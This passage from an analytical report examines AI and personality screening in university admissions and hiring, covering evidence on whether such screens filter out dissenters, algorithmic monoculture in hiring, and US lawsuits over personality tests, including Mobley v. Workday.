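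Outsiders still have trouble checking how Harvard scores applicants. The Justice Department sued in February 2026 for individual applicants' records, to see whether Harvard was obeying the 2023 decision. A judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the government had not taken the required steps before suing (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard*). The government can sue again (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*).

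### AI readers and interviewers since 2025

In December 2023, Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* described Lira and colleagues' tool as a long way from use. Less than two years later, Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader. Louis Hickman, who worked on Lira's study and led the research on video interviews, heads the team behind the Virginia Tech reader.

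Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places in 2025, and each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score every essay on a 12-point scale. An AI model has now replaced one of them, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), and a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university says the AI only confirms human scores and that people make every admissions decision. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the model was trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, and that the university expects to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

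Suppose a reader gives an unusual essay 11 points, and the model, which was trained on few like it, gives it 8. Under the new rule, a second person must read it. The old rule allowed a gap of up to four points between human readers, so a three-point gap would not have triggered another reading. The new rule can also help an essay that a tired reader has underrated. But if the reader and the model both give an unconventional essay a low score, nobody checks it, so the model's training matters most for applicants whom the first reader also scores low.

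The questions also shape what applicants reveal. Virginia Tech's *Ut Prosim Profile* for 2025–26 asks about service to a community, an experience of someone not being included, leadership and a personal goal. An earlier version of the second question, which CollegeVine reproduces, directly invited applicants to write about dissent by asking about a time when they were "not able or allowed to express a different or diverse position or opinion". Applicants can still describe objecting when a group shut someone out, and the change is not evidence that the university wanted fewer dissenters.

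Other universities use AI for different parts of an application:

- **Caltech** has applicants who submit research projects discuss them on video with a chatbot. Academic staff review the recordings. The admissions director told Gecker that they look for authenticity and "a level of joy", which could disadvantage a serious applicant who knows the work equally well.
- **The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill** drew complaints in January 2025, after its student newspaper reported that AI was assessing the grammar and style of essays. The university says trained people evaluate every application.
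- **Stony Brook University** has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which could draw attention to an illness or a death in the family. A summary could also preserve a teacher's remark that a student is "difficult" but drop the explanation.

Medical training programmes have gone further in scoring character. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes software that looked for particular values in applications for hospital training posts. The review reports a sensitivity of 0.64, meaning the software missed about a third of the cases it was meant to find. The software's results were related to who got an interview.

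It is unclear how widely universities use such tools. On 7 September 2026 the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, how many colleges use AI in admissions and how they check that it treats applicants impartially. His letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI, or are considering it, for final decisions. *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026), published the same month, describes a report by the advocacy group Student Defense, which found that safeguards for students lag behind the technology.

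### Scoring attention and emotion in class

Some schools have tried to score pupils during lessons. In 2018 a high school in Hangzhou, China, installed classroom cameras from the surveillance company Hikvision. About every 30 seconds, software classified pupils' behaviour, such as reading, raising a hand or slumping on a desk, and their expressions, such as happy, angry or neutral. It could alert the teacher when pupils seemed inattentive.

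A year later, a primary school in Jinhua, in the same province, had pupils wear headbands made by BrainCo that picked up electrical signals from the brain. A light on the front changed colour according to how well the pupil seemed to be concentrating, and the teacher received the scores. The Guardian reported in November 2019 that the school had stopped using the headbands after an outcry on Chinese social media.

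These systems reward pupils for looking attentive, which is a form of compliance. A pupil who stares out of the window while working out why the teacher's proof is wrong would lose points, but one who daydreams while facing the board would not. Emotion scores also rely on facial movements, which *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found to be an unreliable guide to feelings, partly because people often feel angry without scowling. The European Union has banned most emotion recognition in schools.

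Neither school is known to have used the scores to select pupils. They would matter for selection if they influenced grades or recommendation letters.

### Whether grades reward compliance

Teachers' grades already partly reflect behaviour. Cornwell, Mustard and Van Parys (2013), in *Noncognitive Skills and the Gender Disparities in Test Scores and Teacher Assessments*, found that American primary school teachers rated boys lower than girls with the same test results. The gap almost disappeared once they allowed for teachers' reports of how each child approached learning. Those reports covered attentiveness, persistence, organisation, eagerness and the ability to work independently, so they measured more than obedience.

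Bowles and Gintis argued in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976) that schools prepare children to be obedient workers. They drew on a study of 237 final-year students at one New York high school, who rated each other's personalities. Among students with similar test scores, those whose classmates rated them dependable or punctual got better grades, and those rated creative or independent got worse ones. This is close to direct evidence that independence lowered students' grades, but it comes from a single school half a century ago.

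Larger studies suggest a weaker effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance* (Poropat, 2009) found that academic performance correlated at 0.22 with conscientiousness, 0.12 with openness and 0.07 with agreeableness. If a university admitted the top half of applicants on grades, those admitted would be about 0.06 standard deviations more obedient than the average applicant. This estimate assumes that conscientiousness is the only link between grades and obedience, and that the 0.34 correlation between the two traits in the Paris game show study holds for students. The correlation with openness suggests the opposite effect, since more open people conformed less in the Bern experiment.

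A model trained on grades could learn teachers' preferences, just as one trained on performance ratings could learn managers' preferences. A developer could test for this by comparing students who got the same marks in an anonymously graded exam. If the model scored argumentative students lower, it would have learned something about their behaviour that the exam did not measure.

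## What is lost when independent thinkers are filtered out

A program that marks down argumentative students is unfair to those students. Critics of such filtering usually go further and argue that the institution, and the society around it, lose something too. Their argument has four premises:

1. Screens reduce the share of dissenters among the people an institution admits.
2. Dissenters improve decisions or expose wrongdoing.
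3. Nothing else makes up for their absence.
4. Software does more of this harm than human recruiters did.

A company could harm itself even if only the first two are true. The public also loses if the rejected people cannot do the same good elsewhere. The case against automation in particular holds only if all four are true.

### Why organisations fill up with similar people

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a model of how organisations come to employ similar people, with or without a formal test. People apply to places they think will suit them (attraction), the organisation picks applicants who resemble its staff (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). For example, a cautious graduate applies to an insurance company, where a cautious manager hires her, while an impatient recruit resigns within a year. Jackson and Chung, in *The People Make the Place Complicated*,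 describe this as a cycle that makes an organisation's staff more psychologically alike.

Tests only partly support the attraction–selection–attrition model. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations by more than chance would explain. But in a sample that large, even small differences are statistically significant. A later study, *Testing the homogeneity hypothesis of personality*, found only 10–39% agreement between the personality profiles of people in the same organisation, compared with 56–68% among people in the same country.

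Some of the similarity among colleagues also comes from the work they do. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found similar personalities within organisations and within occupations. An accounting firm may therefore look uniform mainly because it employs accountants.

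*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* offers a more direct test by following three South Korean companies over time. According to Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, the spread of extraversion and other traits narrowed. People may also change to resemble their colleagues. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) calls this socialisation and treats it separately from hiring and leaving.

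These studies measured general personality, not readiness to dissent. They make it plausible that a workforce could gradually lose its dissenters, but they do not show that this happens or how much a hiring test contributes to the loss.

### How many dissenters a screen could remove

Suppose a test score correlates at 0.10 with job performance and at −0.40 with readiness to dissent, all three are normally distributed, and an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants. Compared with all applicants, recruits would average 0.08 standard deviations higher in performance and 0.32 lower in readiness to dissent. The loss is concentrated among the people most willing to object. Strong dissenters, defined as people more than 1.5 standard deviations above the applicant average in readiness to dissent, would make up 6.7% of applicants but only about 2.7% of recruits.

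The table shows how the result depends on the assumed correlation. The last column gives the chance that a randomly assembled team of ten recruits includes at least one strong dissenter.

| Correlation between score and dissent | Strong dissenters who pass | Strong dissenters among recruits | Chance of one in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.7% | 50% |
| −0.10 | 42% | 5.6% | 44% |
| −0.26 | 30% | 4.0% | 34% |
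| −0.40 | 20% | 2.7% | 24% |

The value of −0.40 is a fairly pessimistic assumption. In the Paris game show study, agreeableness correlated with obedience at 0.26, so the third row applies if dissent is the opposite of obedience. In the Bern experiment, agreeableness had no detectable effect on conformity with a group, which is closer to the top row. An employer could find out which row fits its own test by comparing applicants' scores with how often they later object at work.

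### What dissent does for a group's decisions

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth proposed that people who face a persistent majority tend to accept its view without much thought, whereas a persistent minority prompts them to consider more sides of the question and re-examine their assumptions. On this account, a dissenter can help even when she is wrong. For example, an engineer who mistakenly blames a valve for a drop in pressure may still get her colleagues to check the pump.

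In an experiment in the United States and France, Nemeth and her colleagues told some groups to follow the usual brainstorming rule of not criticising ideas, encouraged others to debate and even criticise, and gave the rest no particular instructions. The groups encouraged to debate generally did better than those told not to criticise. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* cites other research in which minority dissent improved creativity, innovation and the quality of decisions.

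Reviews of research on team performance are less favourable to disagreement than experiments, in which participants don't have to keep working together afterwards. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled 268 samples of teams and distinguished four kinds of conflict.

| Kind of conflict | What people disagree about | Average correlation with performance | Middle 80% of settings |
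|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The content and goals of the work | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Relationship | Personal differences | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process | How to carry out the work | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status | Who ranks above whom | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

Task conflict is the closest of the four to the dissent that critics of screening want to protect. On average, its link with performance is slightly negative, but the link varies widely. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, teams with more task conflict perform better in about 38% of settings. Estimates of the average have also changed, from −0.23 in a 2003 review to −0.01 in 2012.

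Some of the negative correlation between task conflict and team performance may arise because failing teams argue more. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict looked more harmful when team members rated their own performance, when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time, and when disagreements about the work went together with personal ones. Work and personal disagreements usually do go together, which makes it hard to hire people who will challenge a plan without causing personal conflict.

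The evidence conflicts on whether dissent helps at the top of an organisation, where it should matter most because bad decisions there do the most damage. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, found a more favourable link between task conflict and performance in top management teams than in other teams. The link was also more favourable in studies that measured decision quality or financial results. The newer review by Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference for top management teams. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, drew on 78 articles about disagreements over strategy among senior managers and concluded that these disagreements, on average, damage relationships and disrupt the exchange of information.

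How a team handles disagreement matters too. DeChurch (2013) pooled 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and found that how members dealt with their differences explained 13% of the variation in performance beyond what the amount and type of conflict explained. A company that hires more dissenters but lets managers shout them down may therefore get the drawbacks of dissent without the benefits.

These reviews measure how much teams disagree, which is not quite the same as whether a team includes someone who would object when it mattered. If everyone on a team keeps quiet about a flaw in a bridge design, the team has little conflict and its performance looks good until the bridge cracks. Researchers who measure performance over a year or two would miss such a case.

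In the earlier example, using Schmidt and Hunter's figures for a $40,000 job, the screen gains the employer about $1.3 million a year on 1,000 recruits but loses it 40 strong dissenters. The employer is worse off only if those 40 would have been worth, on average, more than about $32,000 a year each in ways that performance ratings miss. That seems unlikely in most supermarkets, but in a hospital or a bank, one objection that prevented a disaster could be worth the full $1.3 million.

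### Who exposes wrongdoing

One person is enough to report a fraud, while improving a group's discussions may take several people who speak up regularly. Suppose ten accountants can see that their company is inflating its sales, and only a strong dissenter would report it. On the assumptions above, with a correlation of −0.40, the screen cuts the chance that anyone reports the fraud from 50% to 24%.

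This calculation treats willingness to report wrongdoing as a lasting trait that the score measures, and the evidence for that is poor. In the 2012 experiment that Bègue and colleagues cite, personality measures did not predict who would go along with an unethical request. If this is also true at work, screening with a personality test would leave the number of whistleblowers about the same.

Circumstances may matter more than personality. In the Paris game show study, most participants stopped obeying once the host left the stage, though very few people took part in that version. An accountant's decision to report a fraud may depend less on her agreeableness than on whether her boss is watching and what happened to the last person who complained. In that case, protecting whistleblowers would do more good than changing the hiring test.

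If it worked, a tool based on applicants' past actions, such as HireRight's reported whistleblower prediction, might screen out more whistleblowers than a personality test would.

### When every employer rejects the same people

If one employer rejects a dissenter, another may hire her, but this is less likely if employers all use similar screens. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. The paper examines whether algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions use the same system or systems with shared parts, increases outcome homogenisation.

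In the earlier example with a correlation of −0.40, a strong dissenter has about a 20% chance of passing each screen. If she applies to ten employers whose screens are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 11% (0.8¹⁰). If the screens are identical, the chance is 80%, because failing one means failing all. The table also includes an intermediate case and an applicant with an even chance of passing each screen.

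| The ten screens | Strong dissenter rejected by all | Applicant with an even chance rejected by all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 0.1% |
| Scores correlate at 0.5 | 38% | 9% |
| Identical | 80% | 50% |

Different systems can reject the same people. In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani found that training different models on the same data reliably made their outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended largely on how it was adapted. The effects were generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so a check that compared only men with women could miss people whom every system rejected.

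The best evidence from real hiring is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as trust, altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, much as a culture-fit score compares applicants with existing staff. On average, the models recommended against 42% of applications, which usually meant rejection without human review.

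Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the models had made independent decisions at the average rejection rate, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, again more than expected by chance, though that is only about 21 people.

A likelier cause than shared models is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. If someone played badly because she had a fever, the same result would be used when she applied to another employer in that period. Although 42 models served more than one company, most of these applicants did not face exactly the same model twice.

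Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have to try about 25 jobs they might realistically apply for to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Some of those companies probably used screening software and others did not. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

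This contrast is weaker evidence against shared software than it appears. The fictitious applications were about equally appealing by design, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, and human recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same unqualified people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They therefore cannot say how much of the repeated rejection came from companies sharing a vendor. They also did not measure dissent, so it is unknown whether outspoken people were among those rejected everywhere.

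### Whether competition makes up for the loss

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm does not leave more people without work. Suppose two firms use the same ranking and each hires one person. The first takes the top candidate, and the second takes the runner-up, whom the first firm turned down. As long as the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. The 80% figure assumes that employers keep their cut-offs fixed even if they run short of staff, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

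Their argument is about how many people lose out, while the argument about dissent is about which people do. If a shared ranking puts dissenters at the bottom, they will be the ones without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that one algorithm with an extreme bias against a group would exclude all of its members, while several algorithms with different biases might let some through. But if every employer wants agreeable people and ten vendors independently build tools that favour them, dissenters will do badly with all ten, so using a wider range of software does not help.

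If most companies overlook capable but difficult people, a competitor should be able to gain by hiring them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show why this incentive may not be enough to stop firms from all screening the same way. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, using either their own judgement or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other uses, yet they would hire better people overall if both used their own judgement. The second firm's independent assessment adds information that reusing the same ranking cannot.

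Later work suggests that the damage is limited. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when firms can choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These models measure a market by the quality of the people it hires, so they leave out the cost to customers of a fraud that nobody inside the company reported.

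Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop employers from learning. They simulated people who repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one with the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, everyone who shared that record could abandon it for good. Groups that kept separate records were less likely to all make the same mistake. Similarly, a company whose first two outspoken recruits did badly might stop hiring such people. If its vendor pooled results across clients, the other clients might stop too, and nobody would find out that the first two recruits were unusual.

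An algorithm can avoid this by giving extra credit to candidates it has little information about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study that applied this method to a Fortune 500 company's hiring data and found that it chose a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. They doubt that employers would readily adopt it, because each employer would bear the cost of trying uncertain candidates while others shared the benefit of what it learned.

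Rejected dissenters may also found rival organisations. A programmer who cannot get past a software company's screen can start a competitor, and if she is right about what the company does badly, its customers can switch to hers. This works best in industries that are cheap to enter. A nurse cannot easily open a hospital, and nobody can set up a competing tax office. Outsiders are also badly placed to report wrongdoing because they never see an organisation's internal documents. Their new companies also do not restore any pay that employees elsewhere lost because no union formed.

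A company that has screened out its critics may struggle to replace them by asking a remaining employee to play devil's advocate. Nemeth and her colleagues compared a genuine dissenter with devil's advocates whose own opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it, or was unknown to the group. The genuine dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates.

### Software compared with human recruiters

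Human recruiters also favour people like themselves, as Rivera found at elite firms. Schneider described selection for similarity decades before companies bought AI tools. Different recruiters make some of the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Ten human interviewers may well all dislike the same thing about an outspoken applicant.

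Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations found better or less traditional candidates. They also cite one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory decisions than people who judged alone. None of these studies compared how many dissenters were selected with and without algorithms, so it is unclear whether automation worsens the loss of independent thinkers.

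The risk is greatest where a company trains its screen on its own staff and then hires with it. In the example with a correlation of −0.40, a random sample of 50 recruits would include one or two strong dissenters, compared with three or four among 50 unscreened applicants. A model trained on those recruits would have fewer examples of outspoken people who do the job well, so it might score the next outspoken applicant even lower. This is the cycle Schneider described, except that software does the selecting. The employer can interrupt it, because clients of a vendor like pymetrics choose which employees to use as examples and could include people known for raising objections.

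Software is also easier to check than human interviewers. Bommasani and colleagues could run the same applicants through 495 models and see which models rejected each applicant, but nobody can interview the same person 495 times under the same conditions. An employer could use this method to test whether its model rejects candidates who describe having challenged a manager.

### Applicants who change their answers for AI

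Automation can also change how applicants behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think AI is judging them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected AI to assess them rated their approach at 6.00 out of 7 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.59 among those who expected a person.

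The effect also appeared when participants had something real to gain. Goergen and colleagues offered people a place in a research pool if they did well on a task in which they ranked eight qualities by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge their rankings placed analytical qualities slightly higher. Among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job, those who expected AI assessment rated themselves 4.41 on a scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for the others, although the platform did not allow proper random assignment.

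Modest changes like these can alter who gets a job. In another study, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that required an analytical score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would qualify if AI assessed them but not if a person did. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

People seem to present themselves as more analytical when AI assesses them because they believe it favors analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to judge emotions and intuition, the effect reversed slightly. An employer could therefore reduce the effect by explaining what its tool looks for. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, the researchers' article for managers, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership,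 recommends that employers do this and check whether applicants' answers become more alike over time.

It is less clear that AI assessment makes people present themselves as more obedient. De Bellis says in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* that people become what they think AI wants to see: "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". The main experiments measured only the first of these traits, and an analytical employee may be the first to find a flaw in a manager's plan. Exploratory results from one study come closer to his claim, since people who expected AI assessment also described themselves as less creative, less inclined to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social considerations.

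If dissenters adjust their answers too, a screen will remove fewer of them than in the example. The shift towards analytical answers tended to be larger among less agreeable people, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. The dissenters most likely to fail would then be those who answered honestly about themselves. Others who could hide their objections when applying might keep hiding them at work.

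## Lawsuits and complaints against personality scoring

In most places, an applicant who is rejected for being too independent has no legal claim on that ground. American federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, age or disability, but not by independence of mind. Labour law protects people who organise with colleagues, but not those who are merely argumentative. Challengers therefore argue that the test also excludes a protected group, or that the employer broke rules on collecting and using information. They can win on those grounds without showing that the test screens out dissenters.

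### When a personality test becomes a medical examination

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before offering someone a job, though it may ask whether she can do the work. The Act also forbids tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant who challenges a test as a prohibited medical examination doesn't need statistics about who fails it.

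The leading case on that ban is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center, a furniture rental chain, required employees seeking management jobs to answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). It argued that it had scored the answers for work-related traits, not mental illness. The court held that the test was still a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use could hurt the job prospects of people who had one. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* (Wiggleton-Little and Callender, 2023) reports that employers now mostly confine the MMPI to jobs such as law enforcement.

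Employers can still use ordinary personality questionnaires under the ruling. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, does not count tests of honesty, tastes and habits as medical. An employer can therefore ask an applicant whether she always does what her manager says, but can't ask about symptoms of mental illness such as hearing voices.

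Questions about mood are harder to classify. Kroger rejected Kyle Behm after its test rated him "red". He noticed that some of the questions resembled those doctors had used to diagnose his bipolar disorder, and he filed complaints with the EEOC against Kroger and the six other companies. CVS settled a similar dispute in Rhode Island in 2011 by removing questions related to mental health from its online application.

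### Why trait scores may exclude autistic applicants

A test can avoid medical questions and still exclude people with a disability. Wiggleton-Little and Callender argue that this probably happens to autistic applicants. No single trait defines autism, but they point out that traits can be a statistical proxy for it, much as a postcode can be for race. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Lodi-Smith and colleagues found that autistic characteristics were associated with lower agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and emotional stability, so on most tests an autistic applicant would tend to score lower on the traits employers prefer.

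Suppose autistic applicants average half a standard deviation below others on agreeableness, with the same spread, and an employer rejects the lower-scoring half of all applicants. About 31% of the autistic applicants would pass, compared with 50% of the others. If the employer applied the same rule to a second, unrelated trait with the same gap, about 10% of the autistic applicants would pass both, compared with 25% of the others.

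People who fail personality tests may be good at the job. Wiggleton-Little and Callender cite research in which autistic employees were rarely absent, paid close attention to detail and were patient with repetitive work. They also report that about 42% of autistic people have never had a job, but this figure doesn't show how much personality tests contribute to the problem.

Employers can reasonably reply that they are normally allowed to choose people for their personality, and that a sales manager who wants outgoing staff isn't trying to exclude anyone with a disability. The philosophers Wiggleton-Little and Callender take this reply seriously and find it hard to say whether the tests' unequal results alone amount to wrongful discrimination. They conclude that the tests are unjust because particular features exploit the vulnerabilities of autistic people, and they call for regulation.

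An applicant who wants to prove the effect in court lacks data, because employers may not ask applicants about disabilities and so don't know how many autistic people they reject. Wiggleton-Little and Callender write that vendors have probably not studied the question, and that Kronos, which sold personality tests, told a court it did not track possible bias against people with mental disabilities.

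### The ACLU's complaints about Aon, HireVue and Criteria

The ACLU has tried to get around this gap by complaining to agencies that can demand a vendor's data. On behalf of a biracial autistic applicant, it filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer that had used two of Aon's tests, including the ADEPT-15 personality questionnaire. It argues that the questionnaire measures traits that most jobs don't require and that are closely tied to autism, depression and anxiety. The charges were pending when the ACLU filed a separate complaint about Aon's marketing with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in May 2024.

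The FTC polices false advertising, so the ACLU's complaint to the agency does not have to show that any particular person would have got a job. The ACLU quotes Aon's statements that its tests have "no adverse impact" and that online assessment leaves "no possibility of bias". Aon made the second statement in a guide for test-takers, and the ACLU argues that people who believe it may not realise they should ask for an alternative test. Several pages later, the guide acknowledges that disabilities can make online tests difficult, but it mentions only physical ones, such as impaired vision. Aon told reporters in 2024 that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

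In March 2025 the ACLU filed charges with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. According to a summary by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, a deaf Indigenous Intuit employee known as D.K. had to complete a HireVue interview to apply for a promotion. She says that Intuit refused her request for a human captioner, that the automatic captions were inaccurate, and that she then received feedback criticising her communication. She also says that speech recognition often misinterprets people with non-white accents. Intuit says it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment in this process, which would make the dispute mainly about captions.

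The newest complaint is closest to the *Karraker* case. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test requires applicants to match facial expressions with descriptions of emotions. According to the ACLU (2026), the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism, which would make it a medical examination that an employer may not give before a job offer. The complaint also covers Criteria's personality tests and AI video interviews.

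One weakness in the comparison with *Karraker* is that the MMPI's creators set out to find mental illness, while Criteria sells Emotify as a measure of emotional intelligence. A court would have to decide whether Emotify's resemblance to a diagnostic test is enough to make it a medical examination. The ACLU also argues that Emotify screens out qualified autistic people, a claim that does not depend on whether the test is a medical examination.

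Outsiders often cannot tell how such complaints are progressing. Federal law requires the EEOC to keep charges confidential, and the FTC does not normally announce its investigations. A complaint may therefore end without a public ruling on whether the test was lawful.

### Race and sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, applicants have been able to challenge a test for its disparate impact, even if the employer meant no harm. Under the version that Congress wrote into the law in 1991, a case has three steps:

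1. The applicant shows that the test excludes a protected group at a higher rate.
2. The employer shows that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people in the group.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a pass rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the highest-scoring group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 60% of white applicants pass a test and 42% of Black applicants do, the second rate is only 70% of the first.

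One accepted way to meet the second step is to show a statistically significant correlation between scores and job performance. This can be difficult for a personality test. An employer that finds a correlation of 0.10, the average for general measures of agreeableness, needs about 385 employees in its study for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 44 for a correlation of 0.30.

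Racial gaps in test scores can come from the reference group. Wiggleton-Little and Callender explain that the original MMPI compared everyone with 724 white, mostly rural Minnesotans. They also cite a 1977 study in which Black and Hispanic offenders scored higher than white offenders on negative traits. A 1989 revision used a more representative sample of 2,600 people.

The American retailer Target paid $2.8 million in 2015 to settle an EEOC investigation of three tests it had used to select managers and other professionals. The agency found that the tests disproportionately excluded applicants by race and sex and were not sufficiently related to the job. It also found that one of the tests, conducted by psychologists, was an unlawful medical examination. Target had stopped using the tests and denied doing anything improper.

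In 2018 Best Buy and CVS settled EEOC charges over personality tests they had used in the 2000s. The agency believed the tests had harmed applicants because of their race or national origin. Both companies had stopped using the tests. Because all three employers settled, no court ruled on whether the traits their tests measured were relevant to the work.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest current case may decide whether a software vendor is liable when its customers reject job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within minutes. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

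On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. She held that Workday could be liable under California's anti-discrimination law even for applicants and jobs in other states, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

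She also let Mobley and the other plaintiffs pursue a claim about what Insurance Journal (2026) calls "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. Someone dismissed for reporting wrongdoing could have a similar gap on her résumé, although the plaintiffs do not make that argument.

Workday answered that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let the company appeal early against her ruling that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims.

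The current dispute is about who can sue together. The court provisionally approved a group for the age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its main arguments:

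- Employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject, and each employer chose which features to switch on.
- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the disputed features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

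The comparison between employers is a good reason to doubt that a rejection alone implicates the software. But it doesn't show that the features treated groups equally, because that depends on how often each group was rejected. Even if older applicants did worse than younger ones only at employers that had switched on a feature, individual accounts of rejection could look the same at employers that hadn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

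None of the three disputed features scores personality. According to Lin's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The case once seemed broader, and in 2025 Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* described Workday's tools as including personality tests. If the plaintiffs win, companies that sell personality tests will be easier to sue, but the court will not have decided whether selecting for agreeableness is lawful.

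### The federal retreat from disparate impact

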